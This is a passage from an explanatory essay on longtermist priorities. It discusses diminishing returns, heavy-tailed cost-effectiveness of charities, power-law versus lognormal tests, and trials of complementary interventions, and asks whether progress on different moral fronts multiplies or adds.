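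Broader work, such as improving education or preventing war between great powers, could reduce several risks at once. It also benefits people alive today, which is one reason governments already spend so much on it, so an extra donation may achieve little. Greaves and Tarsney point to long-term forecasting and poor countries' health systems as exceptions that still receive too little money.

The claim about everyday decisions rests on what Greaves and Tarsney call the "many levers" argument. A nutritious breakfast makes someone slightly more productive, which slightly raises economic growth, which has some effect on the far future. If enough is at stake in the far future, even this tiny effect could matter more than how the breakfast tastes. Greaves and Tarsney find the argument suggestive but inconclusive, because nobody knows whether the best long-term work is a hundred times better than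 distributing malaria nets or more than ten billion times better. A low expected score for the future would weaken the argument, because any small change in humanity's prospects would then be worth less.

### What diminishing returns imply

To estimate how much a society should spend on the far future, Greaves and Tarsney assume *logarithmic returns*, meaning each doubling of spending adds the same amount of value. The value of one more dollar is then inversely proportional to the amount already spent. In their example, the world spends 0.001% of GDP, about $1 billion a year, on reducing existential risk, and can spend the rest on present consumption. The best division depends on how much more good an extra dollar does now when spent on reducing risk than when given to people living on $500 a year.

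| Value of an extra dollar for risk reduction, compared with one for the very poor | Best share of world GDP for risk reduction |
|---|---|
| 10 times as much | About 0.25% |
| 10,000 times as much | About 71% |

In the first case, spending should rise 250-fold, which would still be a very small share of the world's income. In the second, splitting the remaining income equally would leave each person about $3,570 a year. Greaves and Tarsney report that advocates of longtermism disagree by at least this much about the current ratio, and they think the whole range is reasonable.

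A very large share needn't mean a grim life for everyone. They describe two possible societies. In one, workers live on rice and beans so that nearly everyone can fight existential threats. In the other, targeted work soon runs into diminishing returns, and the best way to reduce risk further is through good government and a prosperous, well-educated public. They think the first is somewhat less plausible, partly because people would burn out or rebel.

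The same assumption can help a funder divide money between lines of work. If returns are logarithmic and the benefits add up, each line should receive money in proportion to its importance, after accounting for the probability that the model supporting it is true. Suppose that, by this measure, protecting a convergent future is four times as important as work on digital minds. Of every $100 million, $80 million should then go to protection and $20 million to digital minds. If the current division is $90 million and $10 million, the next dollar does over twice as much good if spent on digital minds. A person choosing a career can make the same comparison to find the line of work furthest below the share it should have.

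The rule can't justify supporting every front on a long list. Greaves and Tarsney describe logarithmic returns as a rough model whose support is far from conclusive, and the model is meant for a middle range of spending. Applied to a front with no funding, it implies that the first dollar is infinitely valuable. But a new field may need several full-time people before it achieves anything, so a funder with $10 million may do better to support three fronts properly than to give a hundred fronts $100,000 each.

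## What evidence could tell the models apart

Humanity will have only one long-term future, so nobody can compare many futures to see how their value depends on progress on each front. The available evidence comes from smaller things that resemble parts of the models, such as health programmes, people's reports of their best and worst experiences, and anti-poverty trials.

### What each model predicts

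The table shows what the person who works on digital minds would expect to see under each model if she could watch many civilisations develop. In one model, the value of the future is the product of progress on each front. In the other, value adds up across separate uses of resources, and a few uses hold most of it.

| What she could observe | Fronts multiply | Value adds up, and a few uses hold most of it |
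|---|---|---|
| Gain from a fixed improvement in one place, as everything else gets better | Grows | Stays the same |
| Value of a small, well-used share when everything else fails | Mostly lost | Kept |
| Value of a typical outcome compared with the best | Very low if there are many fronts | Very low |

Both models predict that the best outcomes will be far better than typical ones, so finding a heavy tail doesn't favour either. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to see what happens to one part of a civilisation when another part changes.

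A researcher could also check whether civilisations that did well on one front tended to do well on the rest. This would show how strong the fronts' common cause is, and a strong common cause makes the outlook under the product model much less gloomy. It wouldn't show whether the fronts multiply, because they could rise and fall together however they combine.

### Unequal returns in global health

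Much of the evidence that some uses of resources are far better than others comes from global health. In *The Moral Imperative toward Cost-Effectiveness in Global Health*, Ord (2013) compared 108 health interventions using estimates from the reference work *Disease Control Priorities in Developing Countries*. The estimates are in disability-adjusted life years, or DALYs. A DALY is a year of life lost to early death, or a longer period of disability that is equally bad.

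For every $1,000 spent, the interventions prevented between 0.02 and 300 DALYs, with a median of 5. The best was about 15,000 times as cost-effective as the worst and 60 times as cost-effective as the median. If every intervention received the same funding, the top fifth would produce 80% of the benefits. Ord warned that the real differences may be smaller than estimated. But even if the best intervention were ten times worse than it appeared and the worst were ten times better, they would still differ by a factor of 150.

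The careers organisation 80,000 Hours later looked for the same pattern in other fields in *How much do solutions to social problems differ in their effectiveness?* (2023). It compared the average cost-effectiveness of the top 2.5% of interventions in each dataset with the median and the mean.

| Interventions | Top 2.5% compared with the median | Top 2.5% compared with the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Health in poor countries (Ord's source) | 52 times | 11 times |
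| Health in poor countries (later edition) | 38 times | 10 times |
| Public health in the UK | 120 times | 15 times |
| US social policies that did some good | 68 times | 16 times |
| Schooling in low- and middle-income countries | 220 times | 20 times |
| Cutting greenhouse gas emissions | 18 times | 8 times |
| Schooling in the UK | 2.3 times | 2.2 times |

Some fields, such as UK schooling, don't have a heavy tail, although the UK schooling dataset is small. About 19% of the US social policies did more harm than good, and the worst of these did many times more harm than the typical harmful one.

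The comparison with the mean matters most for the long-term future, because a civilisation that spread its resources evenly over all these uses would get the mean. Excluding UK schooling, it would achieve between a twentieth and an eighth of what it could achieve by using only the best 2.5%. That is a large shortfall, but the fraction is still far higher than the 10⁻²⁰ that tylermjohn suggested for the future as a whole.

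The health data also mostly show differences in cost. In one of Ord's examples, $40,000 can either train a guide dog for one blind person or cure more than 2,000 people of blindness from trachoma, an eye disease that surgeons can treat for less than $20 per patient cured. Both help people with the same problem, at very different costs. The moral power laws hypothesis is about ends as well as costs, and DALYs can't test the part about ends because they convert every benefit into the same unit before anyone compares them.

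Global health offers some support for partial credit, the idea that resources used well keep their value when others are wasted. Ord estimates that eradicating smallpox saved over 100 million lives, for less than $15 each. Those lives were worth saving whatever else went wrong in the twentieth century. But the campaign had a weakest link, since the virus could have spread again from any country that failed to eliminate it. So a project can need every part to go right in order to succeed, even if its value depends little on how other projects go.

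### Why the real differences are probably smaller

If a thousand people buy lottery tickets and one wins, the payoffs are extremely unequal, even though the tickets were all equally good when people bought them. 80,000 Hours uses this example to explain why studies of past programmes can exaggerate the differences between the options someone faces now.

Errors in the estimates have a similar effect. The interventions that look best are more likely to have been overestimated, so later measurements of them will usually be lower. These errors can be large. The economist Eva Vivalt found that a typical study's result differs by almost 100% from the average of earlier studies of similar programmes. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, reported major problems in one of the most prominent sources of cost-effectiveness estimates for aid.

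Malaria bednets show how much a cost-effectiveness estimate can fall. Ord's source estimated that they prevented 90 DALYs per $1,000. By 2022, GiveWell's figures for a leading bednet charity implied about 6, a fifteenth as many. Some of the drop came from donors using up the best opportunities, but 80,000 Hours thinks most of it came from errors in the original estimate. Bednets were still among the best options GiveWell knew of.

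Errors in cost-effectiveness estimates can make value look more concentrated in the top interventions than it is. Suppose cost-effectiveness follows a lognormal distribution and the top fifth of interventions appear to hold 80% of the value. If half the variance in the logarithms of the estimates is error, the top fifth actually hold about 64%, and the top 1% hold 13% instead of the 26% estimated.

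After allowing for such problems, 80,000 Hours guesses that the top 2.5% of measurable interventions in a field are 3 to 10 times as good as the mean. Including work that is hard to measure, such as research and political advocacy, might widen the gap by a further factor of 2 to 10. The upper end of that range rests on impressions rather than data.

In *Why charities usually don't differ astronomically in expected cost-effectiveness*, Tomasik (2014) suspects that many charities differ by at most a factor of 10 to 100, and that those in the same field probably differ by less than a factor of 5. He also thinks that some charities do harm on balance.

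One of his reasons is that every charity has indirect effects. Suppose one charity's direct work does 1,000 units of good and another's does 1, but each also does 50 units by training staff, spreading useful ideas or making people more generous. The totals are 1,050 and 51, so the ratio between them falls from 1,000 to about 21. Donors, staff and ideas also move between charities, so supporting one partly supports others. And if a donor gives to an outstanding charity that would have filled its budget anyway, her money in effect pays for whatever the other donors support instead.

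Uncertainty narrows the gap further. Suppose there is a 90% chance that charity A does 100 units of good and charity B does 1, and a 10% chance that the reverse is true. A's expected value is 90.1, only about eight times B's 10.9, even though one of the charities is certainly a hundred times as good as the other.

These arguments apply only partly to the distant future. Charities affect each other because they share one society, whereas two distant galaxies might have almost no influence on each other. A galaxy full of computers that feel nothing won't do 50 units of good by accident. Uncertainty about what is valuable still applies, and it makes the expected gap between two uses of a galaxy smaller than the gap on any one moral view. But it doesn't shrink the actual gap, so choosing the wrong use could still lose nearly all of the future's value.

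Intuition is a poor guide to how large such gaps are. *Donors vastly underestimate differences in charities' effectiveness* (Caviola, Schubert and colleagues, 2020) reports that ordinary donors think charities are much more alike than they are. 80,000 Hours cites a survey in which the median expert in global health thought the best charity was about 100 times as cost-effective as the average one. If people misjudge the spread among charities that already exist, there is little reason to trust the feeling that most pleasant futures are about equally good. But the experts' estimate could be too high, since they may have been thinking of past results rather than what a donor can expect from the next dollar.

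### How much better the best experiences are

Evidence about ends cannot come from costs. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that the value of experiences is itself heavy-tailed. They quote Bertrand Russell, who wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, and Dostoevsky, who said something similar about the moments of bliss he felt during his epilepsy. They admit that both men were probably exaggerating.

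They also cite a pilot survey in *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis* (2023), where Gómez-Emilsson and Percy propose that the most intense pleasures and pains people can have are at least 100 times as intense as the mildest, and that such extremes are common enough to matter. In 2019, Gómez-Emilsson and Percy recruited 110 people through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and removed 13 who appeared to be bots or weren't answering seriously. The remaining 97 described their most pleasurable and most painful experiences, rated them from 0 to 10, and estimated how many times more intense the top experience was than the second.

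The median answer was a ratio of 2 for both pleasure and pain. If each step down were equally large, six or seven steps would cover a hundredfold range. At least three-quarters of the people whose answers were clear and consistent gave a ratio of 1.5 or more.

Gómez-Emilsson and Percy also simulated people who remember 10, 100 or 1,000 experiences, drawn from either a normal distribution (the bell curve) or a lognormal one. The lognormal simulations matched the pattern of answers better in every case.

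The survey leaves a lot of room for doubt, because people may exaggerate, misremember, or struggle to put numbers on feelings. The respondents' own scores on the 0–10 scale usually implied a smaller ratio than the one they described. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy suggest that the scale squeezes intense experiences together near the top, but respondents may also have said "twice as bad" simply to mean "much worse". Before comparing the simulations with the answers, Gómez-Emilsson and Percy also rescaled each set of ratios to run from 0 to 1, so the comparison tested how the ratios varied between people, not how large they were. A few people exaggerating a lot could produce the same pattern.

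Even a hundredfold range in the intensity of pleasure wouldn't make most human lives extremely unequal in value. A year contains nearly 6,000 waking hours, so one hour of pleasure 100 times as intense as an ordinary pleasant hour would add less than 2% to a year of ordinary pleasant hours. The range matters more if people can one day create minds that stay near the top of it. Creating ordinary minds instead would then lose about 99% of the value on a hedonist view, but not on a view that also counts friendship or knowledge as valuable. The survey covers only human experiences, so it can't show whether other minds could feel far more.

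### Telling a lognormal from a power law

Even if we accept that the best uses of resources are much better than the rest, we may not know how far the tail extends. A lognormal distribution and a power law can give similar values for typical cases but enormously different values for the rarest ones. The table compares a lognormal with a Pareto distribution, the simplest power law, when the top fifth hold 80% of the total in both.

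| Share of the total held by | Pareto | Lognormal |
|---|---|---|
| Top 20% | 80% | 80% |
| Top 2.5% | 60% | 39% |
| Top 1% | 53% | 26% |
| Top one in a million | 15% | 0.1% |

The mean is also about four times the median in both distributions. In Ord's source it is between four and five times the median, which roughly fits either one. The distributions differ most clearly near the top, but a list of about a hundred interventions contains only one from the top 1%. Omitting or misestimating that one could completely change the apparent shape of the tail.

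A common quick test plots how often a quantity exceeds each value, with both axes on a logarithmic scale. A power law gives a straight line and a lognormal gives a curve, but a short piece of a gentle curve looks straight. Farmer and Geanakoplos warn that this test can give ambiguous results when data are limited. They contrast such cases with company sizes, which fit a power law well from one employee to a million.

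*Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2009) recommends a stricter procedure. The procedure estimates the exponent from the data, checks whether a power law with that exponent fits plausibly, and then compares the power law with alternatives such as a lognormal. Clauset and his colleagues tried this on 24 datasets that other researchers had said followed power laws. Many were compatible with a power law, but a lognormal was usually hard to rule out too, and the authors doubted that any test could reliably separate the two without an extremely large sample.

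The same thing happened with health interventions. *Charity Cost-Effectiveness Really Does Follow a Power Law* reports a test of how well a Pareto distribution fits data from the later edition of Ord's source, with a p-value of 0.79. If the data came from a Pareto distribution, 79% of random samples would fit it worse than the actual data do. That is a good fit, but the post adds that a lognormal also fits well.

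For the long-term future, the answer depends on the part of the tail that these samples don't reach. Future people might choose between millions of possible ways of life, and a sample of a hundred health programmes can't show whether the best one in a million holds a seventh of the total value or a thousandth.

### Why the shape can't reveal complements

Even knowing the exact shape of the tail wouldn't show whether the fronts are complements. Multiplying many factors tends to produce a heavy tail, but other processes can produce one too. Farmer and Geanakoplos list nine kinds of process that can generate power laws. In one, called preferential attachment, whatever is already large attracts more growth, as when people move to big cities because so many others live there. A city can grow this way without getting many separate things right.

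Differences in a single factor can also make returns vary widely. According to 80,000 Hours, the death rate from malaria is about 50 times as high in Burkina Faso as in India, and a bednet's benefit is proportional to the chance of infection. The same net can therefore do about 50 times as much good in Burkina Faso.

Cost-effectiveness is effect divided by cost, so it involves multiplication by definition. In the datasets 80,000 Hours checked, dividing by cost made the differences larger. Effects in *AidGrade*, a database of development programmes, are roughly normally distributed, but the database doesn't account for costs or for curing cancer mattering more than curing a cold. Including these would probably make the tail heavier. This evidence doesn't show whether bednets do more good in villages that also have good schools.

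Suppose bednets alone are worth 10 to a village and a school alone is worth 2. Testing each programme separately would give the same two numbers whether a village with both gains 12 or 30, so finding the combined gain requires giving both to the same village.

### Trials that test things separately and together

Researchers can tell the models apart with a four-group trial. In an invented example, one group of schools gets extra money for books, another gets bonuses for teachers whose pupils do well, a third gets both, and a fourth gets neither.

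| Group | Average test score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 50 |
| Books only | 52 |
| Bonuses only | 54 |
| Both | 62 |

Books alone add 2 points and bonuses alone add 4, so if the effects simply added up, schools with both would gain 6 points. They actually gain 12. The extra 6 points are the *interaction effect*:

62 − 52 − 54 + 50 = 6

A positive interaction means the programmes are complements. An interaction of zero means their effects simply add together, and a negative one means each partly replaces the other.

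A positive interaction supports the product model only if it is close to the size the model predicts, which here is small. Books multiply the score by 1.04 and bonuses multiply it by 1.08, so together they should raise it from 50 to 56.16 (50 × 1.04 × 1.08), only 0.16 points more than adding their separate gains would. An interaction of 6 points would suggest something closer to the weakest-link rule, in which books are nearly useless until teachers have a reason to use them.

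An interaction of 0.16 would also be very hard to detect. With four equal groups, an interaction has twice the standard error of one programme's average effect, so detecting an interaction as large as that effect takes four times as many schools as detecting the effect itself. Detecting one 13 times smaller, as in this example, would take nearly 700 times as many. A trial that finds no interaction therefore refutes the product model only if the programmes have large effects or the sample is enormous.

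*Inputs, Incentives, and Complementarities in Education* (Mbiti, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2019) reports a real trial with the same design, which randomly assigned 350 schools in Tanzania to four groups. Seventy received grants of about $6 per pupil, 70 offered teachers a bonus for each pupil who passed a basic test, 70 had both, and 140 had neither.

After two years, the grants alone had made no difference to test scores. There was some evidence that the bonuses alone had helped. In schools with both, scores rose by roughly 0.2 standard deviations, significantly more than the sum of the two separate effects.

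The grants were valuable in schools whose teachers also had a reason to improve, but a donor who had tested only the grants would have concluded that spending money on schools was useless. This is a small example of claim B, that effort on any single front returns little. The grants achieved nothing on their own because weak incentives for teachers were holding the schools back. The trial also shows the limits of the claim, since a donor who knew about the bonuses could have done a lot of good by paying only for grants in the schools that had bonuses.

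The result is strong evidence that grants and bonuses are complements, but weak evidence about how often complements occur. The researchers tested the two together because they had reason to expect that each would make the other more useful. Two school reforms picked at random might not interact at all.

*Unpacking a multi-faceted program to build sustainable income for the very poor* (Banerjee, Karlan and colleagues, 2022) studied a programme in Ghana that gave very poor households a productive asset such as goats, along with training, regular coaching and help with saving. Earlier trials had found that programmes like this could raise incomes for years. To find out whether one part could do the same more cheaply, Banerjee and colleagues gave some households only the asset and others only a savings account with someone to collect their deposits. Neither part alone had lasting effects close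 to those of the full programme.

That fits the idea that the parts need each other, but the trial couldn't show it conclusively, because no group received only the training and coaching. Suppose the full programme adds 10 units of income, the asset alone adds 2, and the savings account alone adds 1. The other 7 units might come from the parts working together, or the training and coaching might have added all 7 on their own. Measuring the interaction would require testing the training and coaching separately too. Four parts have 16 possible combinations, and ten have 1,024.

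### When a broad programme disappoints

If complements are common and strong, improving many things at once should produce unusually large gains. The Millennium Villages Project tried this from 2005 to 2015, investing in farming, health, education and infrastructure in groups of villages across sub-Saharan Africa. Its supporters hoped the improvements would reinforce each other and lift the villages out of poverty.

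Mitchell, Gelman and colleagues (2018), in *The Millennium Villages Project*, compared ten of the project's sites with similar villages elsewhere. The project villages did significantly better on 30 of 40 outcomes, with some of the largest gains in farming and health. But the researchers found no significant effect on poverty, measured by household consumption, and the sites met only about a third of the project's targets.

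The project clearly helped, but living standards show little sign of the large boost its supporters expected. One explanation is that the parts mostly worked separately, so that mosquito nets reduced malaria and fertiliser improved harvests without either making the other much more effective. Another is that the parts were complements, but something the project didn't provide, such as access to larger markets, still held incomes back. We can't tell from the evaluation which explanation is right, because no villages received just one part of the package. The evaluators also chose the comparison villages after the project had begun, so other differences between the villages may have affected the results.

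The second explanation is a little too convenient, because supporters of any failed broad programme can say that it wasn't broad enough. To make the explanation testable, they would have to name the missing part in advance and then show that adding it has a much larger effect in villages that already have the rest than in villages that don't.

Broad programmes can also fail in more ways. In *Data on how much solutions differ in effectiveness*, a forum discussion of the 80,000 Hours research, a commenter pointed out that each multiplier added to a plan increases the chance that the plan won't work at all. The same is true of a package of complementary efforts that depend on each other.

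### Whether past societies succeeded on many fronts at once

History gives some evidence about whether progress on different fronts has common causes. Many societies that kept slaves also subjugated women and punished criminals brutally, and many countries that ended one of these practices later ended or reduced the others. This could mean that something like open debate or wider sympathy improves many fronts together.

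The treatment of animals is evidence against a strong common cause behind progress on different fronts. The richest and freest societies in history also developed industrial farming, partly because the same wealth and technology that improved human lives made it cheap to raise animals in terrible conditions. If we scored those societies only on how they treated people, we would find a strong common cause, but it would look much weaker if we also counted animals. For the person working on digital minds, animals may be the closer comparison, since they also can't campaign for themselves.

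Counting societies is difficult as well. When an empire abolished slavery in dozens of its colonies, that was one decision, not dozens of independent successes. Countries also copy their neighbours' laws, often several laws at a time. In a fairer test, researchers would choose the moral issues before looking at the record and concentrate on societies that had little contact with each other. But few such societies left good records, and judges today would still score them by modern values.

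### From villages to the long-term future

The Tanzanian trial lasted two years, and the gains in its schools came from teachers and books that already existed. Nobody knows whether laws on digital minds and rules for settling space would interact similarly over thousands of years. But the trial shows that complements can be strong enough to make one kind of help useless by itself, so claim B describes something that happens. The 30 improved outcomes in the Millennium Villages show that some fronts can also progress despite disappointing results on another.

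These trials also differ from the product model in a deeper way. They measure whether one thing helps to *produce* another, as bonuses help grants to produce learning. In the product model, one good thing also makes another more *valuable*, as when friendship is worth more to someone who isn't in severe pain. Two fronts could be complements in one sense and not in the other. For example, political freedom might make it much easier to pass good laws for digital minds, even if the happiness of those minds would be worth just as much under a dictator.

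Surveys could give some evidence about whether losses of value add or multiply. Health researchers already ask people how many years of life they would give up to be free of an illness, and Gómez-Emilsson and Percy suggest using similar questions to compare ordinary days with extraordinary ones. Researchers could also ask about two problems, separately and together. Suppose deafness and chronic pain each take away a third of the value of a year. If the losses add, a person with both keeps a third of the value. If the remaining fractions multiply, she keeps 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. In that case, curing her deafness would add a third of a year's value if she had no pain, but only two-ninths if she did.

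The answers would show how people value their own lives, and the value of a whole civilisation may work differently. They would still be more relevant to the product model than another list of charities, because they would test whether a flaw in one part of a life makes the other parts worth less.

The person working on digital minds can look for the other kind of complement as her field develops. If several countries pass similar laws to protect digital minds, she can compare the results in countries with and without independent courts and a free press. If the laws work only in the freer countries, her work depends on political freedom, and she should concentrate on places where it is secure or where others are already defending it. If the laws work about equally well everywhere, she has less reason to worry that failures to protect political freedom will undo what she achieves.
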